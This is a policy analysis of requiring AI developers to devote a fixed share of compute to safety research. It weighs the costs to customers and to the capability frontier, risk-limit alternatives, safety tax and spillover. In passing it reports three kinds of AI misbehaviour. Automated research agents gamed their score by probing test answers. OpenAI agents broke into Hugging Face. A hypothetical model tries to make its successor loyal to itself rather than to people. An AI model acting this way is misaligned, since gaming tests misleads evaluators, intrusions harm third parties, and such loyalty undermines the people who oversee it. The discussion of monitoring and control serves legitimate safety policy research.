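| Source of the compute | Service units lost per point | Risk removed per service unit |
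|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released compute | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The best source of compute for safety depends on how much of the developer's compute customers can use after the frontier reaches the end of the scale. If they can use more than 63.5 percent, delaying the frontier loses more than cutting customers' compute, so it is better to take the compute from customers. Below that threshold, it is better to take it from capability research. Gan's central case assumes that customers can use 95 percent, all but the 5 percent that stays in safety research.

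That assumption seems generous, because it requires the developer to stop all capability research at the end of the period and its customers to start using the chips immediately. A developer with rivals might well continue its research, and some hardware built for training may not suit customer work. In either case, customers would lose less from a delay, and the case for taking compute from capability research would be stronger.

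Slow redeployment does not necessarily have the same effect. If the compute reaches customers gradually over the 6 to 24 months after completion, finishing on time becomes even more valuable, because any delay postpones the whole expansion while service is becoming more valuable every month. But if customers' ability to use compute grows on its own schedule, regardless of when the developer finishes, finishing early gives them little that they can use. Capability research then becomes the cheaper source if customers would need more than about 53 months from the start of the period to be able to use all the compute.

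The threshold also rises as the floor rises, because each unit of compute taken from customers does more harm when they have less left. It reaches 95 percent when customers keep only 22 percent of the compute. Below that share, taking compute from capability research does less harm, even in Gan's central case. A 25 percent floor met entirely from customers' compute leaves them with 25 percent, slightly above that share. On this calculation, the opening case is therefore near the largest floor that should be met from customers' compute alone.

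### What reverses the answer

For the smaller floor in the table, Gan finds that a few parameters can reverse the result:

- **The research share.** If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at the start, it should fund additional safety work however much compute customers could use later. A developer with that much research compute loses little time by giving up one more point. Below 42 percent, customers should pay even if they could never use any of the released compute.
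- **The response of research to compute.** Capability research should pay if e is below 0.31, since cuts then cause little delay, and customers should pay if e is above 0.85.
- **The value of extra service.** Gan's square root means that the last unit of customer compute is worth half as much as the average unit. If it were worth a quarter as much, the threshold would be 240 percent, and capability research should always pay. If it were worth three-quarters as much, the threshold would be 43 percent, and customers should pay in every case Gan considers.

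Gan cites short-run estimates of how AI customers respond to prices, which suggest that the value of extra service falls very quickly. Taken literally, these estimates put the threshold at about 60,000 percent, so capability research should be worthwhile under any plausible assumption about later use. But customers who can do little with extra AI output this month may reorganise their work around it within a few years, so long-run demand probably responds more to prices. The answer could depend entirely on how quickly the value of extra service falls, and Gan chose a rate without estimating it.

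### How much compute capability research really takes

The research share is the easiest of these parameters to check. Gan's assumed 50 percent looks about right for OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the company split its compute roughly evenly that year between inference and research and training combined, after a higher research share in 2024. Gan cites an earlier Epoch estimate that puts the 2024 share at about three-quarters of compute spending. If both are correct, OpenAI's research share fell from above the 64 percent mark to below it in a single year.

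Anthropic has gone the opposite way. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60 percent of its compute spending in 2025. Gan also uses Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to put the share spent on serving paying customers at no more than 38 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent therefore went to other uses in the first half of 2026, well above 64 percent. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

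That conclusion is less secure than it appears, because the 73 percent includes free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude and some safety research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million out of $8.95 billion. Excluding it, at least 66 percent of spending went to training, research and internal use, up from about 52 percent a year earlier. If 6 percent of that was safety work, as in Anthropic's sample week in July, the remainder is about 62 percent, slightly below the point at which the answer changes. The true figure could be higher, since the 66 percent is a minimum, or lower, since some internal use has nothing to do with research, so Anthropic's accounts can't show which side of that point it falls on.

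Serving customers uses only 27 points of Anthropic's compute, which is a more practical reason to take the safety compute from research. The company may not control all of those points, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and notes that developers may be unable to redirect such compute to research. A floor that required another 20 points of safety compute would have to take some from capability research, whichever source Gan's calculation favoured.

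The delay is also smaller when a developer starts with a larger share of its compute in capability research. A developer that starts at 65 percent and gives up 20 points loses less than a third of its research compute, and Gan's formula then gives a delay of 2.1 months instead of 3.0. OpenAI split its compute more evenly in 2025, so the original three months remains the better estimate for it. The same 25 percent floor could therefore delay the two companies by different amounts and narrow or widen the gap between them.

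## How much safety does the extra compute buy, and should the share stay fixed?

A larger safety share makes AI safer only if developers can turn compute into useful safety research. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 are the best evidence that they can. AI agents did the research in both, so the amount of research depended more on compute than on the number of people available.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on a small version of the problem of how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to train a stronger model using only those labels. The score is the fraction of the performance gap that their method closes, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

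The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. The team tried another high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was only half a point, small enough to be noise. The team suspects that it applied the method badly. The agents also cheated in ways the team hadn't predicted. Some worked out the answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. They could submit as often as they liked, so the 97 percent figure probably overstates how well their methods work.

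In August, a broader second study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, targeted ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on a single chip. The team rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities or that copied good behaviour from a stronger model.

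According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while six experienced researchers closed 20 percent. But the 85 percent is from the best of more than 150 attempts, while the 20 percent is an average over the researchers' ideas. The agents' method did only about 20 percent better than the best human idea. The researchers also had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas.

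The methods may also have reduced the models' abilities by an amount the study was too small to detect. The models followed instructions less accurately after all ten winning treatments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These treatments passed Chen and colleagues' filter because it could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. They say the filter rules out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

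The test closest to real development used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. In this test, though, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same score used to measure the result, which came from Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations.

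### From benchmarks to severe risks

Neither experiment shows that more compute would prevent a catastrophe caused by a much stronger system. The agents succeeded where they could measure success quickly and often. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some dangerous failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. When each test takes that long, an agent can test far fewer ideas. The team also did not check whether the improvements would last through extended training on other tasks.

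Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. That would be worse than slow progress. People cannot easily check the results of much alignment research, so errors can affect the final judgment of whether a model is safe to release. The August team chose its ten failures partly to avoid this problem.

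People already struggle to check automated research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes in dense jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. A safety floor can provide compute for more agents, but people still need time to understand what those agents did.

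The experiments were also tiny. A fifth of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would pay for almost 100,000 repeats of the April experiment. In that experiment, agents left to choose their own directions soon converged on the same few ideas, and the team got better results by giving each agent a different starting point. Nobody knows how many different starting points there are, or how much the last 10,000 agents would add to the first 1,000.

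### What a larger share buys in Gan's model

Gan tries to quantify the reduction in risk. Gan models catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI, and assumes a 75 percent chance of it over the 18-month period if developers go at full speed with a 5 percent safety share. Both the 75 percent and the 18 months come from an illustrative example by AI Futures Project. The results below assume the 75 percent figure is right.

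Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At a 5 percent share, the danger at any given level of capability halves about every eight months. Gan chose this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure was AI Futures Project's guess for what a system of outside risk assessments could achieve, and Gan decided to apply it to a pause. Gan notes that this choice makes safety research productive.

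The table assumes that customers give up the extra compute.

| Safety share | Service that customers lose | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | none | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 11.5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 11.5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |
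| 25% throughout | 25% | about 46% | about 12% |

Gan reports most of these results, but the last row and the 14.2 percent come from applying the same formulas. Under these formulas, if the 20 points in the last row came from capability research instead of from customers, the risk would be about 36 percent rather than 46, and completion would be three months late.

In both risk columns, the early schedule with many steps removes a little under half of the total danger, because Gan keeps the productivity of safety research the same and changes only the starting risk. The columns are therefore not separate tests of the policy. Someone who thinks the true risk is 25 percent can accept Gan's proportions only by also accepting the productivity assumption that produces them.

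### Why five times the compute does not buy five times the safety

Gan writes the speed of safety learning, compared with its speed at a 5 percent share, as:

learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

The first half needs no dedicated compute. It includes what a developer learns by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share doubles that half.

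Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises learning speed by about 21 percent, and going from 5 to 25 percent raises it by 62 percent. The gains shrink as the share grows, so going from 20 to 25 percent adds only 12 percent of the original speed. Gan assumed the half and the square root rather than estimating them from data. The Anthropic experiments cannot supply better values, because each tested agents with one small budget and neither measured a reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

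The result depends even more on how productive safety research is to begin with. Gan holds the underlying danger fixed, sets the safety share at 14.5 percent, and varies productivity:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at a 5% share | Risk at a 14.5% share | Cut in total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times the assumed rate | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |
| Assumed rate | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
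| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| A quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |

The last column adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe because a probability close to 100 percent can hardly change. The risk in the second column rises as productivity falls because the original 5 percent share also protects less. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, a regulator who nearly tripled the safety share would lower the risk by only about one percentage point, and customers would lose a good deal of service.

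In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both a low monthly risk and a limited delay. The monthly risk limit is close to the 1 percent per company that AI Futures Project uses as an example, and the delay limit is again 12 months. Without any protection, the most capable model in the scenario would pose about 57 times the permitted risk, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. That takes 17.2 months if all of the developer's compute goes to safety research. The developer has at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

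A 25 percent share looks inadequate by this standard. On the same learning curve, the required 5.8 halvings of risk would take about 29 months, while the most capable model would arrive after 18 months, or 21 if the safety compute came out of capability research. The share would reduce the risk a lot but still leave it well above the limit. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so a regulator would have to write the rule without knowing which line of the table above applies.

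### The case for spending early

A regulator can get more safety at the same cost to customers by starting with a high share and lowering it later. In the first table, the early schedules cost customers as much as a constant 14.8 percent share, but the best of them leaves the risk almost seven points lower.

Gan gives two reasons for devoting a larger share of compute to safety early on. What a developer learns in the first few months protects against nearly all of the danger, because three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale. Customers also lose less when they give up compute early. The developer has fewer chips and weaker models then, so a tenth of its compute does much less useful work for customers than a tenth a year later. In the best plans, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10 percent a month for as long as the rules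 let both vary.

AI Futures Project's plan to raise its floor from 5 to 25 percent is compatible with lowering the share later, because the 5 percent is a trial for the years before Gan's 18 months begin. A regulator could follow both by requiring 5 percent now, 25 percent or more when that period starts, and gradually less after that.

The most extreme version puts all compute into safety first and starts capability research later. Because its compute keeps growing, a developer that starts a year late can repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. In Gan's companion paper, this lowers the risk to 8 percent even at the lowest productivity for which the plan keeps both promises. However, customers get no service for two years, so this version is more useful as a limiting case than as a policy.

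Gan also finds that a regulator who doesn't know how safety research works can choose a constant share that does almost as well as the best constant share. Gan considers 13 possible versions of safety research, which differ in how productive it is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator must choose one constant share without knowing which version is true. Under a rule that reduces customers' service by 11.5 percent, the best such choice leaves the risk at most 0.15 percentage points higher than the best constant share for the true version would, in the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability. This is consistent with the advantage of early spending, because the result compares constant shares only with each other.

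If safety work has no spillover, the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each share, and more safety research reduces risk in every version. The regulator should therefore require as much of it as the budget allows, whichever version is true. We can infer little from this result about how safe anyone would be. In one of the ten versions, where danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent risk of catastrophe even though it is nearly the best constant share available.

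### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project and Gan agree that reserving a fixed share of compute for safety slows capability progress mostly while AI is relatively weak, but they disagree about how bad that is.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "early" for two things. Gan's early schedules shift safety compute earlier without changing when capabilities arrive. AI Futures Project is talking about extra months before the next capability arrives. So a developer could do most of its safety research early and still slow down late.

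Gan and AI Futures Project do differ, however, on when to delay capability research. When Gan allows plans that also cut capability research, the best ones mostly cut it near the start. An early delay postpones every later capability, which gives safety research more time before each one, and the models in use during the delay are still fairly weak. AI Futures Project would rather have the delay near the end, when better AI can help.

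Whether a month near the end is worth more depends on how much safety research speeds up as AI improves. Gan's baseline assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast over the period but don't make safety research more productive. The second assumption is hard to believe after the Anthropic experiments, in which the agents were useful because they were capable. Gan also tests a threefold rise in safety productivity and finds that early spending is still better. Late spending could be better only if productivity rose more than 3.2-fold.

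Putting a tenfold rise into Gan's timing condition doesn't reverse it either. But Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount, so a developer learns no more per month from 5 percent of a much larger stock of chips than from 5 percent of the original stock. If safety research also benefits in proportion to the square root of the growing stock, a rough calculation with the same condition shows the ratio of safety to customer compute rising through the early part of the period. The case for early spending therefore depends on at least one of Gan's two assumptions being roughly right. It would also be weaker if lessons from early models did not apply to later ones.

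### Fixing the share or fixing the risk

The AI Futures Project proposes regulating the risk directly to address the timing problem. Outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees, and each would estimate the chance that the company's planned work causes a catastrophe over some future period. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit.

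The example of 1 percent a month follows from the 40 percent target. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe means that the monthly chances add up to about 0.51, or just under 1 percent per month for each of three frontier developers over 18 months. AI Futures Project calls this enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It proposes the figure because it doubts that the United States could do much better alone without falling behind China.

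As Gan explains, a fixed share determines when each capability arrives and lets the risk vary. If safety research yields little, the developer spends its 25 percent and still builds the dangerous model on schedule. A risk limit holds the risk fixed and lets the dates vary, so the same developer has to slow down or stop, possibly for years, and a rival may overtake it. A regulator who mainly fears losing the lead has a reason to prefer the share. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe should prefer the limit, as long as assessors can measure what it restricts.

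A risk limit also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a compute share doesn't require. Suppose a developer catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one instead of to people. A requirement to spend a quarter of its compute on safety research would not oblige the developer to do anything about that model. Under a risk limit, it would probably have to withdraw the model until it had a fix, or fail its next assessment. AI Futures Project adds that companies might agree to use safer methods that need ten times as much compute, since this would lower each company's assessed risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could also go faster.

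### Weaknesses that the proponents concede

The approach relies on assessors who can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. AI Futures Project accepts that competent assessors would first have to exist, and that the government would have to give their judgement real weight. METR has already assessed risks at several companies, but its report contained no numerical estimates, which this system would need. The event is also hard to define. An AI takeover might happen in many small steps, and if the definition requires an unmistakable one, such as a billion deaths, governments could lose the power to respond before it is met. Earlier signs, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's data centre, are more useful but still somewhat vague.

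Companies would also press the assessors to find their systems safe. AI Futures Project thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure, and warns that a badly run system might displace rules that are harder to game. A hostile government official could also pressure assessors to punish a particular company, and nobody could prove that a pessimistic estimate was biased. A compute share, by contrast, applies equally to every frontier developer. Bribery is possible under both rules, but an auditor can more easily show that a company spent compute on something forbidden than that an estimate was biased.

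The assessments may also miss dangers that one company's work creates elsewhere. If thieves or competitors can easily copy a developer's models, keeping capability low for longer limits what they can take, and a constant share does this. An assessor looking at the company's own operations over the next few months might not count this benefit.

Finally, a limit on near-term risk gives developers little reason to do safety research that takes years to become useful. A company can pass this month's assessment by monitoring its current models, and a project to understand models two generations ahead won't change the result. AI Futures Project lists this among the limitations of its preferred rule. This is a good reason to keep a safety floor alongside a risk limit, because the floor requires the company to use compute for safety research whether or not it helps with the next assessment.

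## Does safety work also make AI systems more capable?

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, and this spillover offsets part of the slowdown that a safety share causes. But a safety measure can also make a finished model worse at its job or more expensive to run, an effect known as the safety tax.

In the opening case, suppose a unit of compute spent on safety advances capability one fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. A developer that moves 20 units from capability research to safety then loses the equivalent of 16 units of capability research. If it moves the 20 units from serving customers instead, it gains the equivalent of 4 units, and the frontier advances faster than it would without the rule.

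### Training on human preferences

The best-known case of spillover began as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, published a method for training an AI system to pursue goals that are hard to write as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

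OpenAI used this method on its GPT-3 language models and called the result InstructGPT. In the 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally.

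The small model was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, though it did not know more. GPT-3 often just continued their text. The direct gain was in service output, since a model a hundredth of the size costs far less to run. The method probably also had a large indirect effect on the frontier, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into building stronger models.

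The same training also made InstructGPT less accurate on several standard tests, including translation from French. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. A later study by Lin and colleagues, cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), similarly found that preference training weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. So a single method can have both a large spillover and a safety tax, and which one a researcher finds depends on the test.

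### What safety training costs a model

The most detailed measurements of the tax are in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The team trained each of three open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of training data, one with a short, fixed line of thought before a flat refusal and another, called SafeChain, with long reasoning before the refusal. They then tested the models on 1,000 new harmful prompts and on difficult mathematics and science questions.

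Training the main model on short refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on the difficult questions fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. The underlying model had scored 40.8 percent before reasoning training, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still answered 30.8 percent of the harmful prompts.

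The table gives the results for all three models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Accuracy before | After short refusals | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After short refusals | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

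With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost one point, or about two questions on the test. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled what the model would have produced anyway. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer. The accuracy lost for a given amount of safety evidently varies, and the SafeChain paper had even reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests.

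The amount of compute used for safety training is also a poor guide to how much capability a model loses. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, which is negligible compared with what a safety floor would require, yet some rounds undid most of the gains from reasoning training.

The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead compares a model's reasoning score before and after the training, and counts a tax only if the score falls. That definition fits the evidence better, because researchers keep finding ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning, or filtering safety examples written by an existing reasoning model. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate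 difficulty and rewards the model only for what can be verified.

Commercial models probably lose less capability from safety training than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained for safety in a separate last step that included no reasoning problems, whereas DeepSeek says the final round of training for its R1 model covered helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. But safety training still reduces some capabilities. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with automated researchers, all ten winning safety treatments made the models follow instructions less accurately.

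When safety training makes a model less capable, the loss mainly affects the service customers receive. The developer can keep the version from before the training and use it for its own research. The loss then doesn't slow progress at the frontier, but the less safe version does the research.

### Costs that recur with every use

Some safety measures monitor a model without changing it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons, added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model when the company published them in early 2025. A version from January 2026 added only about 1 percent. It checks every exchange using signals from inside the model, which takes very little compute, and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

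In the opening case, customers get 45 units of compute. Checking everything they do would take 8.6 of those units with the older filter and less than half a unit with the newer one. Switching filters therefore frees about 8 units, more than the 5 the developer allocates to all its safety research. Research that reduces the compute needed for safety measures is also a kind of spillover, although it increases the amount of service the developer can provide rather than advancing frontier capabilities.

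Monitoring AI agents takes more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, puts it at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, varying by workload. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

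This design also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, so its total compute use may fall as that of Anthropic's filter did. The drop may be smaller, because an investigator has to follow everything an agent did over a long task rather than read one exchange.

The 20 percent overhead from OpenAI's safety monitoring applies only to the work that must be monitored. That work includes trial-and-error training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools, and all tool use by Astra, which was then unreleased. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, adds that the company doesn't plan to bill customers for the monitoring. Much of the cost therefore falls on research, unlike the cost of a filter on customer traffic.

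Gan's formula gives a rough upper limit on the delay. If all 50 units of capability research in the opening case were monitored inference, monitoring would use 8.3 units and leave 41.7 for research. The developer would finish the 18-month period about one month late, or about two weeks late if monitoring covered only half of the research.

OpenAI also had one-time delays and expenses. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that many other workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them to safer environments, and that the company moved safety research first. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost", and outside experts estimated that the compute for investigating the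 break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

The distinction matters for a safety share because only one-off expenses shrink relative to a growing company. For a developer that doubles its compute every six months, a one-off $15 million soon becomes a minor expense. A 20 percent overhead grows with the work it covers, so it takes the same fraction of that work every year until somebody finds a more efficient method.

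The monitoring could slow OpenAI's research or speed it up, depending on what the company would have done without it. It delays research by up to a month compared with running the same agents unmonitored. But OpenAI had already paused much of this work because it considered continuing unsafe, and monitoring speeds up research compared with a longer pause.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

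A regulator who wanted to support only safety work that doesn't also make AI systems more capable would need to tell safety progress from capability progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks can do this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

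A correlation of 1 means the more capable of any two models always gets the better safety score, and −1 means it always gets the worse one. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
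| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions do not vary with a person's age, sex or race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that would help to make biological weapons | −0.88 |

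About half of the benchmarks largely measured general ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. For example, Huang and colleagues use GPQA to measure how much reasoning ability models lose in safety training, but researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves have used it as a safety benchmark. The same ten-point rise on GPQA would count as capability progress in one literature and as safety progress in the other.

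The correlations show that more capable models score better, but they don't prove that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. How researchers use a benchmark can matter as much as which one they choose. For example, one common measure of how well a model's confidence matches whether its answers are right has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across models, but it can still isolate an improvement when researchers compare training methods on the same model.

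The study's models all date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models were common. *Safety Tax* offers a small, more recent check, with three models trained from the same base model. The base model gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the prompts. Reasoning training made all three models better at science and more likely to give harmful answers, and the models that gained most in accuracy also gave the most harmful answers. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results fit the earlier finding that models don't automatically get better at refusing harmful requests as they become more capable.

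### Which work would a floor add?

Developers already have good reasons to do safety work that makes their models more useful. OpenAI trained its models on human preferences without a regulator ordering it to, and Google published a similar way of training models to follow instructions in 2021 without any particular safety aim. If a mandated safety share counts such work, it adds little safety and hardly slows capability progress, because developers would have done most of the work anyway.

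A floor adds most when it pays for work that developers would otherwise skip, such as studying a rare failure that no customer has noticed. That work usually has little spillover, so each unit of compute that moves into it from capability research slows the frontier by nearly the full amount. A regulator who sees that a floor has caused no delay should therefore ask whether it has changed anything. (Developers could also have relabelled existing work, which would look the same from outside.)

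Ren and colleagues also argue that researchers should work on safety problems that will remain or get worse as models get bigger, and leave those that shrink with size to the next model. By that standard, a floor should target models' flattery of users rather than their repetition of common misconceptions.

The conflict is only partial. OpenAI adopted its expensive monitoring without a legal minimum, since an AI break-in at another company is bad for business, and some customers may pay more for a safer model. Other safety work improves every developer's models but isn't profitable for the one that does it, because rivals can copy the result. A legal minimum could add such work without delaying progress much. This work is probably the best argument that a safety share need not slow progress, but nobody has measured how much of it there is.

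AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. Its publication rule is meant to change developers' incentives instead. A company that used its reserved compute for capability research would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors, so it would prefer to do that research with its other compute. Real safety research would still produce capability gains, and because the research is published, a developer might gain from its rivals' work as well as its own.

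Strict publication could also make the research less useful. AI Futures Project points out that a company might keep its best models and code out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, and safety results from an outdated system may not apply to the current one. It suggests instead that the research stay private while outside auditors estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The regulator would then adjust the floor based on that estimate.

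### Choosing a share without knowing the spillover

Gan adds spillover from safety work to capabilities to the model by counting each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Nobody has measured this fraction. AI Futures Project's figure of 5 points for a 25 percent safety floor implies the same fraction, but it is also a guess.

The table applies Gan's formula to the opening case, in which safety rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The row for one-half illustrates the effect of a larger spillover.

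| Capability value of a unit of safety compute | Capability research pays | Each pays half | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months late | 1.3 months late | on time |
| One-fifth of a unit | 2.2 months late | 0.7 months late | 0.4 months early |
| One-half of a unit | 1.2 months late | on time | 1.0 month early |

Spillover from safety work to capabilities means that a floor slows progress less, which suits people who want progress to continue but not those who want to slow it down. With a spillover of one-fifth, a regulator who wanted the original three-month delay would have to set the floor at about 30.5 percent instead of 25, and take all of the additional safety compute from capability research. If the compute came at customers' expense instead, the floor would bring dangerous capabilities forward, leaving safety researchers less time to prepare for them.

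Spillover also causes most of the difficulty in choosing a share in advance. Three of Gan's 13 possible versions of safety research include it. Under the 11.5 percent limit on lost service, the regulator in Gan's central case chooses a 14.5 percent safety share, which reduces service to customers. Compared with the best constant share for the true version, that choice adds no risk in the ten versions without spillover and up to 5.9 percentage points in the other three.

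The regret arises because a regulator who doesn't know whether spillover exists has to choose a share that keeps customers' loss of service within the limit even without it. When spillover does exist, it brings better models to customers sooner, so a 14.5 percent share reduces their service by less than the limit allows. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research and stay within the limit. In the version that adds only spillover, the chosen share leaves a 58.7 percent risk, and an informed regulator could have lowered it to about 53.2 percent.

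If the regulator knew in advance whether safety work has spillover, the worst regret would fall from 5.9 points to zero. Knowing whether safety research is unusually unproductive would leave it at 5.9. The exercise considers only constant shares and assumes the regulator gets the answer free and without error, so Gan does not conclude that measuring productivity is worthless.

None of the 13 versions includes a safety tax. If the extra research led to safeguards that used a fifth of customers' compute, customers would lose more service than Gan calculates, and a share that seemed to be within the limit could exceed it. A regulator could test for both effects in a trial with a low floor, but only if it tracked the quality and running costs of the models that customers use as well as progress at the frontier.

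## How do developers respond to a quota, and can compliance be checked?

A safety floor makes every other use of compute more expensive. Suppose chips rent for r per unit and a fraction q of a developer's compute must go to safety work that it doesn't value. The developer must then rent 1/(1 − q) units to get one unit for its own use, so that unit effectively costs r/(1 − q). Under a 25 percent floor, it has to rent a fourth unit for every three it wants, and each of the three costs a third more. The price rises faster than the floor. A 5 percent floor adds about 5 percent to the price, while a 50 percent floor doubles it.

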